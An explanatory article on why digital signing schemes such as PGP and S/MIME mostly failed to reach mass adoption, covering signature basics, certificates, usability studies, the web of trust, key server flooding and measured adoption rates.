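# Why past schemes for signing digital content mostly failed to reach mass adoption

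## What a signature proves and how adoption is measured

A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a file and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A successful check shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. Since the early 1990s, engineers have built several schemes on this idea to let people check where an email, a domain record, a program or a photograph came from.

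Most of these schemes found few users. PGP, an email encryption and signing program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, relies on users to certify each other's keys. Its rival, S/MIME, depends on certificates for individual email users. DNSSEC, which signs the records behind domain names, burdens domain owners before anyone benefits. Code signing for software differs in that operating systems enforce it, but malware authors have abused it widely. Camera makers have sold models that sign their photographs. HTTPS, used on the web, and DKIM, which mail servers use to sign outgoing messages, did spread. The newest attempt concerns provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of content, including media made with AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed provenance records, known to the public as Content Credentials.

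### From file to signature

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the hash or digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal agencies, requires that it be computationally infeasible to construct a file that yields a chosen digest or to find two different files with the same digest. The digest can therefore stand in for the file, and changing even one pixel or comma produces a different digest.

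The signer's software combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient gets the file and the signature, and their software computes a new digest from that file. It then runs a calculation with the signer's public key, which succeeds only if the signature matches both the new digest and the public key.

A toy version of RSA, one of the methods that NIST approves, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's digest is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the digest. If somebody had altered the file so that its digest became 5, the remainder would not match it. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and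 use the factors to calculate the private key. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, too large to factor by any publicly known method, and real software also pads the digest before signing it.

### Certificates, revocation and timestamps

Checking a signature mathematically shows which key was used to sign a file, but not who owns that key. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it, and the signature would still pass the mathematical check. NIST therefore distinguishes verification, which is only that check, from validation, which also requires assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair.

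That assurance usually comes from a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, company, domain or device. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate and signs it with the CA's own key. Checking software starts with a short list of CAs to trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the Internet's standard for certificates, describes how the software extends that trust to an unknown signer. A CA on the list certifies another CA, which certifies the signer, and the software checks every signature along the chain. Together, the authorities, certificates, rules and software are called a public key infrastructure (PKI).

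Certificates expire on a set date, but a certificate authority (CA) must revoke one sooner if, for example, an employee leaves, a company changes its name, or a thief copies a private key. In the classic design, the CA publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers, which checking software downloads. Cooper acknowledges that the delay between lists is a weakness. If the CA publishes a new list once a week, software may keep accepting a stolen key for up to a week. An online query at the moment of checking can shorten the delay, but the checker must then trust the service that answers.

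Expiry and revocation cause problems for content that people keep for a long time. Someone may want to check a photograph twenty years after it was signed, long after the photographer's certificate has expired, and a thief with an old key can put any date on a new forgery. A trusted timestamp addresses this by providing a third party's signed statement that a signature existed at a given time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies the usual procedure. The signer sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the content, and it leaves the requester's identity out of the timestamp.

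Under Pinkas's *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, a timestamp keeps an old signature valid only if it dates from before the certificate expired and before any revocation. But if a thief takes a key on Monday and the CA revokes the certificate on Friday, anything the thief signs and timestamps in between will still pass verification unless the CA backdates the revocation to the theft.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

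A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to sign particular bytes, but not that the key's owner meant to sign them. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, pointed out that most people keep their private keys on ordinary computers, where a virus can use them and an attacker can show the owner one document but submit another for signing. They also objected to how PKI vendors used the term "non-repudiation". To a cryptographer, it means that a third party cannot forge the signature, but the vendors had lobbied for laws that turned it into a legal liability for key owners. Under the laws of Utah and Washington, Ellison and Schneier wrote, the owner of a key with an approved certificate was responsible for whatever the key signed, no matter who was at the keyboard. A credit card customer, by contrast, could dispute a charge and leave the merchant to prove it.

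The holder may also be someone other than the person the viewer has in mind. Ellison and Schneier imagine receiving a certificate for "John Robinson". The recipient may know only one John Robinson, but the CA may know many, and the mathematics can't show whether the certificate belongs to the one the recipient knows. They found a similar mismatch on the web, where some certificates named a hosting company while the page displayed another business's logo.

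A signature also does not prove that the content is true. C2PA, in a document on the security of its own standard, gives the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television. The camera correctly records and signs what came through the lens, but the viewer mistakes the image for a picture of a real event. Similarly, a signature on a program identifies its publisher but does not show whether the program steals passwords.

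People can also read too much into a failed check. A check fails when content is forged, but it also fails when a harmless service shrinks a photograph or reformats a message, because these changes alter the signed bytes.

### Signing as against encryption

Much of the evidence on email comes from studies that cover signing and encryption together, although the two have different requirements. Encryption hides a message from everyone except the recipient, while a signature leaves it readable and lets the recipient confirm who sent it and detect changes. A sender can sign with only their own key pair, but encrypting requires the recipient's public key, so the recipient must already have set up a compatible system.

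*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) reports the use of S/MIME and PGP in 81.6 million emails of 37,089 users at a large university. Of these emails, 2.8% were signed and 0.06% were encrypted, which is more than forty signed messages for each encrypted one. Signing was still rare, but quoting only the encryption figure would make it look far rarer. The best-known usability test gives a single figure for both tasks. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar gave participants 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, and most of them failed. That result alone does not show how many could have signed a message.

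### Four conditions, and why they multiply

Four parties have a hand in whether a signature does any good. The signer signs the content. The carrier, for example a mail provider or a social network, passes it on. The checker is the software that verifies the signature, and the viewer is the person who sees the result. For the scheme to matter, the signer has to sign, the signature has to survive the carrier, the checker has to check it, and someone has to act on the outcome. (Sometimes software does the acting, as when an operating system refuses to run a program.)

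Each condition has a rate. The signing rate is the share of all content of a given kind that carries a signature. The checking rate is the share of content, or of users, for which software verifies the signature. The rates in this table are invented.

| Condition | Who mainly controls it | Invented rate | Share of all content left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content carries a signature | Signer, or the maker of the signer's tools | 50% | 50% |
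| The signature survives | Carrier | 40% | 20% |
| Software checks it | Checker | 50% | 10% |
| The viewer notices the result | Viewer, and whoever designed the display | 20% | 2% |

Each rate applies to what the previous step left over, so the calculation is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. None of the four rates looks hopelessly low by itself, yet for 98 files in 100 the signature makes no difference to anyone. Some people who notice a result won't act on it, so 2% is probably too high. Even if every potential signer took part, the result would rise only to 4%. A scheme with perfect signing, survival and checking, but whose viewers noticed only one result in fifty, would also end at 2%, so the final figure isn't enough to identify which step is failing.

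Measured rates should be multiplied with care, because a checking rate from one population is weak evidence about signed content that circulates in another. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) describes large S/MIME deployments inside companies and governments, where one IT department can set up both sender and recipient. Mail within such an organisation may meet all four conditions, while mail the same employee sends outside it meets only one.

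The second condition is the easiest to forget, because the signer and checker can both do everything right and still fail. Privacy Enhanced Mail, an email security system from the late 1980s and early 1990s, let senders sign messages that people without the software could still read, but mail servers could alter the text in transit and invalidate the signature. C2PA designed its records so that a checker can detect tampering, but it states that they do not protect against someone removing them altogether.

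### What counts as mass adoption

Mass adoption means that all four rates are high among ordinary users: most content of the kind carries a signature, most signatures arrive intact, common software checks them automatically, and the result changes what people or programs do. No agreed threshold separates success from failure. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, counts a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed. It lists three signs of failure: mainstream products do not support the protocol, nobody has installed it or switched it on, or nothing uses it. Every new protocol shows all three at first, so the paper advises waiting perhaps five to ten years before judging one, and PGP has been available for thirty-five years.

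A high signing rate also matters because it makes a missing signature informative. In another invented example, there are 1,000 genuine photographs and 10 fakes, and no faker can obtain a signature. If 5% of the genuine photographs are signed, 950 genuine photographs and 10 fakes are unsigned. A missing signature then raises the chance that a photograph is fake only from 0.99% to 1.04%. If 99% of the genuine photographs are signed, 10 genuine photographs and 10 fakes are unsigned, so the chance rises to 50%. Carriers that strip signatures make a missing signature less informative by adding genuine photographs to the unsigned group.

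A scheme can have a high adoption rate by one measure and a low rate by another because different parties control each rate and have different incentives. For example, Clark and colleagues report that major mail products widely support S/MIME but few individuals have adopted it. The choice of denominator also matters. At the university with 81.6 million emails, 5.46% of users had ever signed or encrypted anything with S/MIME or PGP, which counts a person who tried it once the same as a person who signed daily for years.

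The rates also affect each other. *Email Encryption & Digital Signatures*, a University of Kansas help page, says that ideally everyone would sign all their email, but that senders might want to sign only if they know the recipient's program can verify the signature. This advice is sensible for one sender, but if everyone follows it, senders will wait for better verification, while makers of mail programs have little reason to improve it when so few messages are signed.

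Researchers suspect three causes of the low rates: usability (people cannot work the software), key management (people struggle to obtain, protect and replace keys, and to find out whose key is whose) and incentives (the people who do the work are not the ones who benefit). These causes are hard to separate. Clark and colleagues observe that much research on encrypted email assumes better usability alone will speed adoption. They doubt this because users in surveys and interviews also report little concern and see no need for it. Thaler and Aboba emphasize incentives. They consider the chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody deploys a protocol because nobody else has, a symptom, and argue that a protocol succeeds most easily when the people who must do the work also gain the most from it.

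## PGP: users certify each other's keys

Phil Zimmermann designed PGP to work without certificate authorities, partly because he wanted to put strong cryptography beyond the control of governments. Each user decides which public keys to accept and whom to trust to vouch for strangers' keys. Zimmermann gave the program away on the Internet in 1991. Clark and colleagues recount that the US Customs Office then investigated him for breaking export laws. He published the source code as a printed book in 1995, and the authorities dropped the case a year later. Businesses mostly chose S/MIME, so secure email users were divided between programs that could not read each other's messages. Clark and colleagues think this split probably slowed the adoption of secure email in general.

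Several programs now use PGP's message format, under the name OpenPGP. The most common is GnuPG, a free program also known as GPG.

### What a user has to do

A new user first makes a key pair. PGP keeps the private key on the user's computer, encrypted with a pass phrase. The user publishes the public key by mailing it to friends or uploading it to a key server, a public database where anyone can file a key under any name. To check a friend's signature, the user must get the friend's public key from the friend or from a key server.

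Because the server does not check names, the user should also verify the friend's key. Users usually do this by comparing fingerprints, which are short hashes of the key, by phone or face to face. If the fingerprints match, the user can sign the friend's key. This signature, called a certification, records the user's claim that the key belongs to the person named on it, and other people may rely on it. After this setup, signing a message takes little more than a click and the pass phrase, and the recipient's program checks the signature.

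Users must also prepare for losing their key or having it stolen. Nobody can restore a lost private key or a forgotten pass phrase, so the user needs a backup. No CA can revoke a stolen key, so the user must publish a signed revocation notice. Making that notice requires the private key, so a careful user prepares one in advance. In PGP 5.0, as Whitten and Tygar noted, this meant backing up the collection of keys, revoking the key, making a second backup that included the revoked key, and restoring the first. The notice has no effect until other people receive it. In his manual, which Clark and colleagues quote, Zimmermann told users to get the word out quickly and added "good luck!"

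### The web of trust

Users can't phone every correspondent to check their key, so PGP lets them rely on certifications by people they already know, in a network called the web of trust. PGP gives each key two ratings. Validity is how sure the user is that the key belongs to the person named on it. Trust is how far the user relies on that person to certify other keys. The ratings are separate because a friend with a valid key may still be careless about certifying others. When enough trusted people have certified a new key, the program automatically marks it as valid.

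Suppose Alice meets Bob, compares fingerprints with him, certifies his key and marks him as someone she trusts to certify others. Bob then compares fingerprints with Carol and certifies her key. Alice has never met Carol, but when a message arrives with Carol's signature, Alice's program finds Bob's certification and accepts the key as Carol's.

Now suppose Bob never checked Carol's key, and Alice downloads a key labeled "Carol" from a key server. A message signed with that key passes the mathematical check, but the signer could be Carol or anyone who typed her name when creating a key. If Bob then certifies the key as a favor, without calling Carol, Alice's program presents the message as Carol's, although nobody has learned anything new about who wrote it. Alice can't tell from the certification whether Bob checked.

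Users therefore have to distinguish three decisions: whether to accept a key themselves, whether to vouch for it to others, and whether to rely on its owner's judgment about other keys. Whitten and Tygar worried that people would read "validity" and "trust" in their everyday senses and change the ratings without realizing that the program calculates validity from trust. Users also have to build the web of trust by hand, checking one key at a time. Zimmermann wrote that PGP "was originally designed to handle small personal keyrings".

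### Three laboratory studies

For their 1999 test, Whitten and Tygar recruited twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five colleagues. The test monitor answered email as the colleagues and gave hints when something went wrong.

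Ten of the twelve participants published a public key. One of the other two made a key pair for each of his colleagues but none for himself. Seven participants encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not open it. Only four got a correctly signed and encrypted message to the whole team. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted it for him.

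Participants had less trouble signing than encrypting. Everyone who managed to encrypt a message, even with the wrong keys, also managed to sign it, apparently eleven of the twelve. But of the eight who downloaded their colleagues' keys, only three wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine, and none used PGP's validity and trust ratings. PGP verified signatures automatically when it decrypted a message, but Whitten and Tygar could not tell whether anyone paid attention to the result. They also asked three of the most successful participants to prepare a revocation notice in advance. One revoked a test key and thought he had finished, one revoked her real key and wrote that she didn't know what to do next, and the third ignored the request.

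*Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) reported a pilot study of six novices using PGP 9. A step-by-step wizard now helped users make their keys, and the program encrypted and decrypted in the background. All the participants could read encrypted mail, but none could send it, partly because the program didn't show, while they were writing, whether it would encrypt the message. None managed to sign a message either, since the only way was to right-click a small icon in the system tray. None verified keys successfully, and several did not understand that they had to sign a key to mark it as verified. The researchers also sent plain text made to look like a message that PGP had decrypted, and two of five participants could not pick out the genuine messages. Six people are too few to give reliable percentages, but they all failed at the same tasks.

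In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They put ten pairs of friends, all university students, in separate rooms. One friend had to send encrypted tax details, and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code. Nine pairs failed. The tenth needed the full 45 minutes, and one of its members had already learned about public key cryptography. Seven pairs repeated the mistake from 1999 and encrypted with the sender's own key. One participant mailed his friend his private key and its password. Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, in the bottom 15% of products. One student said of using it outside the laboratory, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." The task required only encryption, so the result is evidence about handling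 keys, not signing.

### Interface or certification model?

Whitten and Tygar blamed PGP 5.0's interface, although it had clear buttons and menus and looked good by the standards of ordinary software. They concluded that security software needs its own kind of design, one that quickly gives users an accurate picture of what keys do. Simson Garfinkel disagreed. According to Sheng and colleagues, he attributed the usability problems to PGP's underlying model of certification. If he is right, a better interface can solve only part of the problem, because every user must still do the work of a certificate authority.

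The 2006 pilot offers some support to each side. By then PGP's makers had automated much of the program but not certification, and participants did no better at certifying keys than in 1999, which fits Garfinkel's argument. But the signing command was hidden behind an icon, an interface fault the makers could have fixed without changing the web of trust. Most of the Mailvelope pairs failed before they reached certification because they didn't know whose key to encrypt with. The same problem would trouble people in any system that makes them handle keys themselves.

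Clark and colleagues review several experiments that test the certification model more directly by replacing it with a trusted server that finds the right key automatically. Participants completed their tasks and liked the systems. In one experiment, they still preferred the server to exchanging keys by hand after the researchers explained the server's security limits. All the work that Clark and colleagues review on making email keys easier to manage abandons the web of trust.

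These results favor Garfinkel, with some reservations. Ruoti and colleagues doubt one of the good scores because the mock-up had the recipients' keys built in, so participants did not have to wait for a friend to set up PGP. Automated designs that use a key server also bring back an authority, since users must trust the server to name the right owner of each key. Garfinkel and Robert Miller built a different type of system, in which the program accepts and remembers the first key it receives from a correspondent. This needs no authority, but nobody has verified the first key, and critics say that users cannot tell a legitimate change of key from an attack.

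Whitten and Tygar suggested hiding the validity and trust ratings from beginners, who mostly wanted protection from eavesdroppers and would accept any key they were given. An unverified key still keeps out a passive eavesdropper, but it is much less useful for checking a signature, whose main purpose is to show who signed.

### Keeping keys for years

The laboratory sessions lasted 90 minutes at most, but users may have to maintain a PGP key for decades. Clark and colleagues list Zimmermann himself and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda among the experts who were abandoning PGP. Valsorda complained that long-term keys were difficult to maintain.

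Old keys become weak as computers get faster, and replacing them undoes part of the web, because a new key has no certifications from other people and its owner has to collect them again. The volunteers who build Debian, a widely used version of Linux, identify themselves to each other with PGP keys. In early 2014, Clint Adams counted 994 keys in the project's main collection, of which 612 were only 1,024 bits long, a length specialists no longer considered safe (*Re: State of the debian keyring*). Developers replaced a huge portion of the collection, mostly during that year (Wolf, *Learning from our keyring*). Certifications age too. In 2025, Kleine-König described this problem among Linux developers in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*. Many had certified each other long ago, when the hash function SHA-1 was in use, and GnuPG no longer regards SHA-1 as secure.

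A more serious weakness of the key servers was that anyone could attach a certification to anyone else's key, and the servers never deleted anything. Robert J. Hansen announced that in the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers had used this to flood his key and that of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, another prominent OpenPGP developer. Gillmor (2019), in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 bogus certifications on his key. They made the key so large that in most cases GnuPG could no longer import it from the servers. On a computer that already held the flooded key, checking one of Gillmor's signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, instead of much less than one. Software that could not fetch the key also could not learn whether Gillmor had revoked it.

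Hansen said in PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust* that the key servers' design had seemed sound in the early 1990s, but that developers had known about its problems for well over a decade. The servers were hard to repair because their method of copying keys from one another relied on every server applying the same filters. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019), which began as a message to the Tor anonymity project, advised users to stop using key servers altogether. Gillmor recommended a new server that passes on revocations but discards certifications by third parties, and publishes a name only after the owner of the email address has agreed. Such a server can't be flooded in the same way, but it also doesn't distribute the certifications that make up the web of trust.

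### The Python package index

The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers download add-ons for the Python language, let developers upload PGP signatures with their packages until May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) justified ending this with a survey of the 1,069 keys that had produced about 50,000 signatures in three years. Roughly 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers, so a downloader would have had trouble finding them. Nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an identity, which left 36% of all the keys available on the servers, unexpired and validly linked to an identity.

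Even this figure is generous, because a key passed if it carried usable information about its owner, whether or not anyone had confirmed that information. The survey also counted keys, not signatures, and a few good keys might have signed many packages. Stufft allowed for this by assuming that the good keys had made every signature, which would still have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in those years.

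The signing rate had been higher before. A participant in the forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* had found signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016, but had not tested whether they were valid. Hardly anyone checked them even then. In an exchange that includes Warsaw's *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (2016), Stufft said he knew of only one tool that supported verifying them, a Debian program called uscan. Debian's packagers had to enter each signer's key by hand. Stufft added that when a check failed, they often turned checking off for that project or put in the new key without investigating, either of which could let an impostor's upload through.

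Some Python users objected to the removal. One argued in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* that the number of signed packages was irrelevant because some people had verified the signers of the packages they used. The signatures did work for those people, but PyPI's maintainers had to weigh that benefit against the effort of making every new storage feature handle PGP signatures.

Python's developers later stopped signing releases of the language itself with PGP, starting with Python 3.14 in October 2025. Under their proposal, anyone who had verified releases with PGP would have to switch to a newer system called Sigstore or find some other check. LWN explained that Sigstore relies on central authorities to confirm who signed, so developers no longer have to keep keys.

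### Where PGP signing still works

Many Linux computers check OpenPGP signatures every time they install updates, and most of their owners never notice. Debian signs a list of hashes covering its packages, and the matching public key comes with the operating system. Debian's package manager, APT, checks the signature and the hashes before it installs anything. The user doesn't have to make keys, compare fingerprints or read verification messages.

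SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to newsrooms, works in a similar way. In September 2026 SecureDrop announced it would replace its 2021 software signing key. Trusted staff keep the current key on equipment with no network connection, and existing installations will switch to the new one automatically. Both projects use PGP's signature format but not its web of trust. Each publisher vouches for its own software, and users' computers receive the publisher's key along with the software.

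The web of trust survives among some software developers. In December 2025 the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked on a mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". Another subscriber suggested Debian's developers, who still hold parties to check and sign each other's keys. Funk (2025), in *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

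The kernel developers built their web of trust after intruders broke into their servers in 2011. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, asked developers who wanted their access back to supply keys that their colleagues had certified. Since then, according to the *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, administrators have assumed that an attacker could compromise any part of the infrastructure at any time, so they trust developers' keys and never the servers. A developer needs certifications from two others to join.

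This arrangement has advantages that ordinary email lacks. The members are experts who work together for years, and a developer without a certified key can't get in. An administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, also maintains all the kernel developers' keys by hand, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation. The report acknowledges that few other projects could justify the effort.

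### PGP in 2025 and 2026

Even the kernel's web of trust may not last. At a developers' conference in October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) called its technology outdated in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*. They said that it doesn't scale, and that it doesn't protect privacy because anyone who uses it must be able to see who has certified whom. They were promoting their own replacement, in which software agents exchange credentials for their owners, but Ryabitsev's manual work supports their point about scale.

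In December 2025 a researcher disclosed a set of flaws in GnuPG. One makes it easy to fake a signature that fools people who open a message with the tool in the obvious way. According to MRMCD's *The gpg.fail aftermath* (2026), the summary of a talk the researcher gave that September, the developers fixed some of the flaws but not that one. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer, had instead published a post calling the feature behind it harmful.

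Koch is also at the center of a split in the OpenPGP standard. He rejected the direction of a years-long revision by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, and in 2023 he backed a rival specification, LibrePGP, which GnuPG follows. The task force published its version in 2024 as RFC 9580, which Sequoia and other programs have adopted. Programs on both sides can still read the older format. But each specification defines a new type of key, and a program that supports only one specification cannot check signatures made with the other's new keys. A signer who wants every recipient to be able to check a signature therefore has to stay with the old format.

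Ubuntu 26.10 includes Sequoia's tools alongside GnuPG's (Rudra, 2026, *Ubuntu 26.10 Will Have a Rust-based GnuPG Replacement*). In December 2026, APT's developers disabled one of the signature methods it had accepted through GnuPG (Linuxiac, 2026, *APT 3.3.9 Package Manager Updates Cryptographic Policies*). A Linux distribution can make such changes for all its users with a software update, whereas PGP's email users have to replace their own keys and persuade their friends to verify the new ones.

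## S/MIME: certificates for individual email users

S/MIME removes two of the tasks that PGP users failed at in lab studies. A CA vouches for each key, so users don't have to compare fingerprints with friends. Common mail programs such as Outlook, Apple Mail and Thunderbird can also sign and check messages without extra software. If PGP's problem was its web of trust, as Garfinkel argued, S/MIME should have spread much further.

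### Getting and keeping a certificate

A user applies for a certificate from a CA or an employer's IT department and shows control of the email address, typically by answering a message sent there. In the safest arrangement, the user's computer makes the key pair and sends the CA only the public key. The CA returns a certificate that ties the key to the address, and sometimes to a name or employer. The user then loads the certificate and private key into the mail program, often from a single password-protected file. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) counted eight or nine steps for this import alone, depending on the program.

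After that, signing can be automatic. HTW Dresden's *sign and encrypt*, a German university's help page, recommends setting Outlook to sign every message. Each signed message includes the sender's certificate, so the recipient's program can check the signature against its list of trusted CAs without looking up a key. The recipient sees a certificate symbol at the top of the message and can click it to learn who signed and whether the certificate is valid.

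Individuals can find it hard to buy a usable certificate. Mueller's *Analysis of the S/MIME ecosystem*, a 2024 conference talk, reports on certificates bought from each of the ten vendors whose CAs Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, trusted for email. None of the ten was judged satisfactory. Some vendors controlled the customer's private key, which would let them sign as the customer, and some failed to produce a valid certificate. A certificate that works in one mail program may also fail in another, because Apple, Gmail, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep their own list of trusted CAs. Davidson's *S/MIME by Root Program* (2026) compares these lists.

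Users must repeat part of the work every one to three years, when their certificates expire. *Phasing out Legacy S/MIME Certificates* (Wilson, 2024) announced a plan to cut the maximum lifetime from 1,185 days to 825. A shorter lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key but makes renewals more frequent. Users who change keys at renewal must also keep the old ones, because even the rightful recipient cannot read an encrypted message without the matching private key (Graz University of Technology, *Email and Digital Signature*).

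Users who move to a new computer or add a phone have to copy their private key and import it again. The University of Cologne's *Signing and encrypting e-mails* has separate instructions for Thunderbird, Outlook, Apple Mail and the iPhone. The university knows of no free or built-in Android mail app that handles S/MIME and is easy to configure.

Automation could remove many of these steps. The industry's rules have covered automated certificate issuance since July 2025, according to *Latest S/MIME Baseline Requirements 2025*, a blog post by the certificate seller Certera. Mueller's team had already built a prototype for Thunderbird that needed at most one click.

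### Johnny 2: remembering keys instead of certifying them

In *Johnny 2*, Garfinkel and Miller (2005) tested key continuity management, their system for remembering keys. It keeps S/MIME's message format, but the mail program creates the user's key pair and certificate automatically, without a CA. Their prototype put a yellow border around the first message signed with a new key, a green one around later messages signed with the same key, and a red one if the key for that address changed. Unsigned messages got a gray border.

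The 43 participants had never used secure email. As in the 1999 PGP test, they played campaign workers with a secret schedule, but this time impostors emailed them to ask for it. One kind of impostor used a colleague's address with a different key, another wrote from an address the participant had never seen, and a third sent an unsigned message. Some participants used an ordinary mail program, some used one with the colored borders, and some had the borders and a short written briefing on what the colors meant.

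The borders made participants significantly less likely to fall for the impostors overall. The briefing helped most against the changed key, the attack that remembering keys can expose. Impostors with a new address still fooled many people, because a genuine stranger's first message also gets a yellow border. Many participants used the Sign and Encrypt buttons without instruction, though some thought encrypting the schedule would protect it even when they were sending it to the impostor.

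These novices did much better with signatures than the novices who had to manage PGP keys, which supports Garfinkel's view that the certification work was the main obstacle. The experiment did not cover years of use, in which honest people replace their computers and trigger red borders. A CA would not necessarily have stopped the impostor with a new address either, because anyone can get a genuine certificate for an address they control. The certificate helps only if the recipient notices that the address is wrong.

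### One university over 27 years

*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, a study of 81.6 million university emails, provides the best evidence of what people do outside the laboratory. About 2.3 million of the messages (2.8%) were signed, and about 49,000 (0.06%) were encrypted. Roughly 2,000 users (5.46%) had ever used S/MIME or PGP. Even if outsiders sent half of the signed messages, those 2,000 users would have signed more than 500 each on average. Evidently, some people signed routinely and almost everyone else never signed anything.

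Users were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP, though few used either. The difference fits the idea that certificate authorities and built-in software support help adoption.

People who used more than one mail program signed and encrypted less, probably because a key installed on an office computer can't be used on a phone until the owner copies it across. The study was observational, so people with several programs may have differed in other ways too. Still, the pattern is a problem for S/MIME, which ties each user to a private key and was designed before reading mail on several devices became normal.

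Pairs of S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates still encrypted only 3.36% of their messages to each other on average. Missing keys on second devices may explain some of this, but probably not all of it, which suggests that people who could encrypt saw little reason to. The figure doesn't directly measure signing, which the same population did far more often.

Data from a single university can't establish a rate for email in general. University members can ask an IT department for help, which most private users can't do, while a bank or ministry can order its staff to sign. The data also go back to the mid-1990s, before most mail programs supported either system, so the averages may understate recent use. Still, accounting for these limits seems unlikely to raise the 2.8% figure to a majority.

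### 41 million certificates

Many organizations publish their members' certificates in online address books so that correspondents can encrypt mail to them. In *S/MINE*, Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025) queried 2,879 of these address book servers and collected 41,692,142 different certificates, of which 38,374,783 met the technical requirements for use in mail programs.

This count does not measure how many people sign email, because a certificate stays in an address book whether or not its owner ever uses it. About 16 million of the usable certificates contained no email address. Some certificates are meant for signing documents but carry the same label as email certificates. The *2025-12-03 Minutes of the S/MIME Certificate Working Group* (2025) record that participants hoped this practice would end. The group is part of the CA/Browser Forum, the association in which CAs and software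 makers agree on rules for certificates. Davidson, who took the minutes, also noted that the collection was large but not necessarily representative.

Only about 20% of the certificates led back to a CA that common applications trust. The rest may still be valid, because a company can run its own CA and set its employees' computers to trust it. Signatures then work normally inside the company, but a customer's mail program won't trust that CA by default, so the customer may see a warning on a genuine message.

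The researchers found vulnerable keys in 71,214 certificates, about one in 500. Öndarö and colleagues report that most of the certificates with weak or compromised keys had expired. Poor compliance was far more common. CAs had begun to follow the forum's new minimum rules for S/MIME, but most of the trusted certificates in the collection still did not meet them. In follow-up work presented to the forum, the team found owners reusing the same key across successive certificates, often for about six years in total. Reuse spares owners the trouble with old encrypted mail, but it also means a stolen key stays useful for longer.

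Öndarö and colleagues concluded that the system was "generally heading in the right direction", with weak algorithms disappearing and CAs issuing better certificates. The forum is still tightening its rules, and a version from November 2026 will require CAs to log, from March 2027, how they checked each applicant's control of a mailbox or domain. These changes make certificates more reliable for people who already have them but do little to persuade others to get one.

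### Why recipients gain little

*Secure Email* (Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues, 2021) reports that 78% of surveyed email users wanted to be sure that nobody else could write email in their name, which a signature seems to offer. More than 60% did not know that tools such as S/MIME and PGP existed.

Signing one's own mail doesn't stop an impostor from sending an unsigned message under the same name, and because so little legitimate mail is signed, a missing signature raises no suspicion. Mail programs cannot easily warn about missing signatures either. Web browsers have moved toward warning about insecure pages instead of marking secure ones. *Johnny, you are fired!* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2019) considers the same approach for email but calls it infeasible as long as most emails are unsigned, since users would see warnings constantly.

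Even when a sender signs a message, the signature may be invalid by the time it arrives. S/MIME allows two formats for signed messages. In one, the text is inside the signature data, where mail servers are less likely to alter it, but a recipient whose program lacks S/MIME cannot read it. In the other, the text stays readable and the signature follows as an attachment, but older mail software tended to change line endings or character encoding, which invalidated the signature. Müller and colleagues found that Outlook 2016 used the first format by default and Thunderbird used the second.

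Mailing lists cause another problem because many add a footer to each message. All but one of the S/MIME programs in the 2019 tests showed a signature as valid only if it covered the whole email, so an added footer is enough to stop them from showing it as valid. Müller and colleagues still preferred this strict rule, because a program that accepts partly signed messages lets a forger put false text in the unsigned part. USecureD's *Send S/MIME-Signed Email* (2016), which draws on Garfinkel's doctoral thesis, advises organizations to send signed mail even though some mail systems damage it, because otherwise nobody will find and fix the faults. The first organizations to follow that advice have to deal with the damaged messages.

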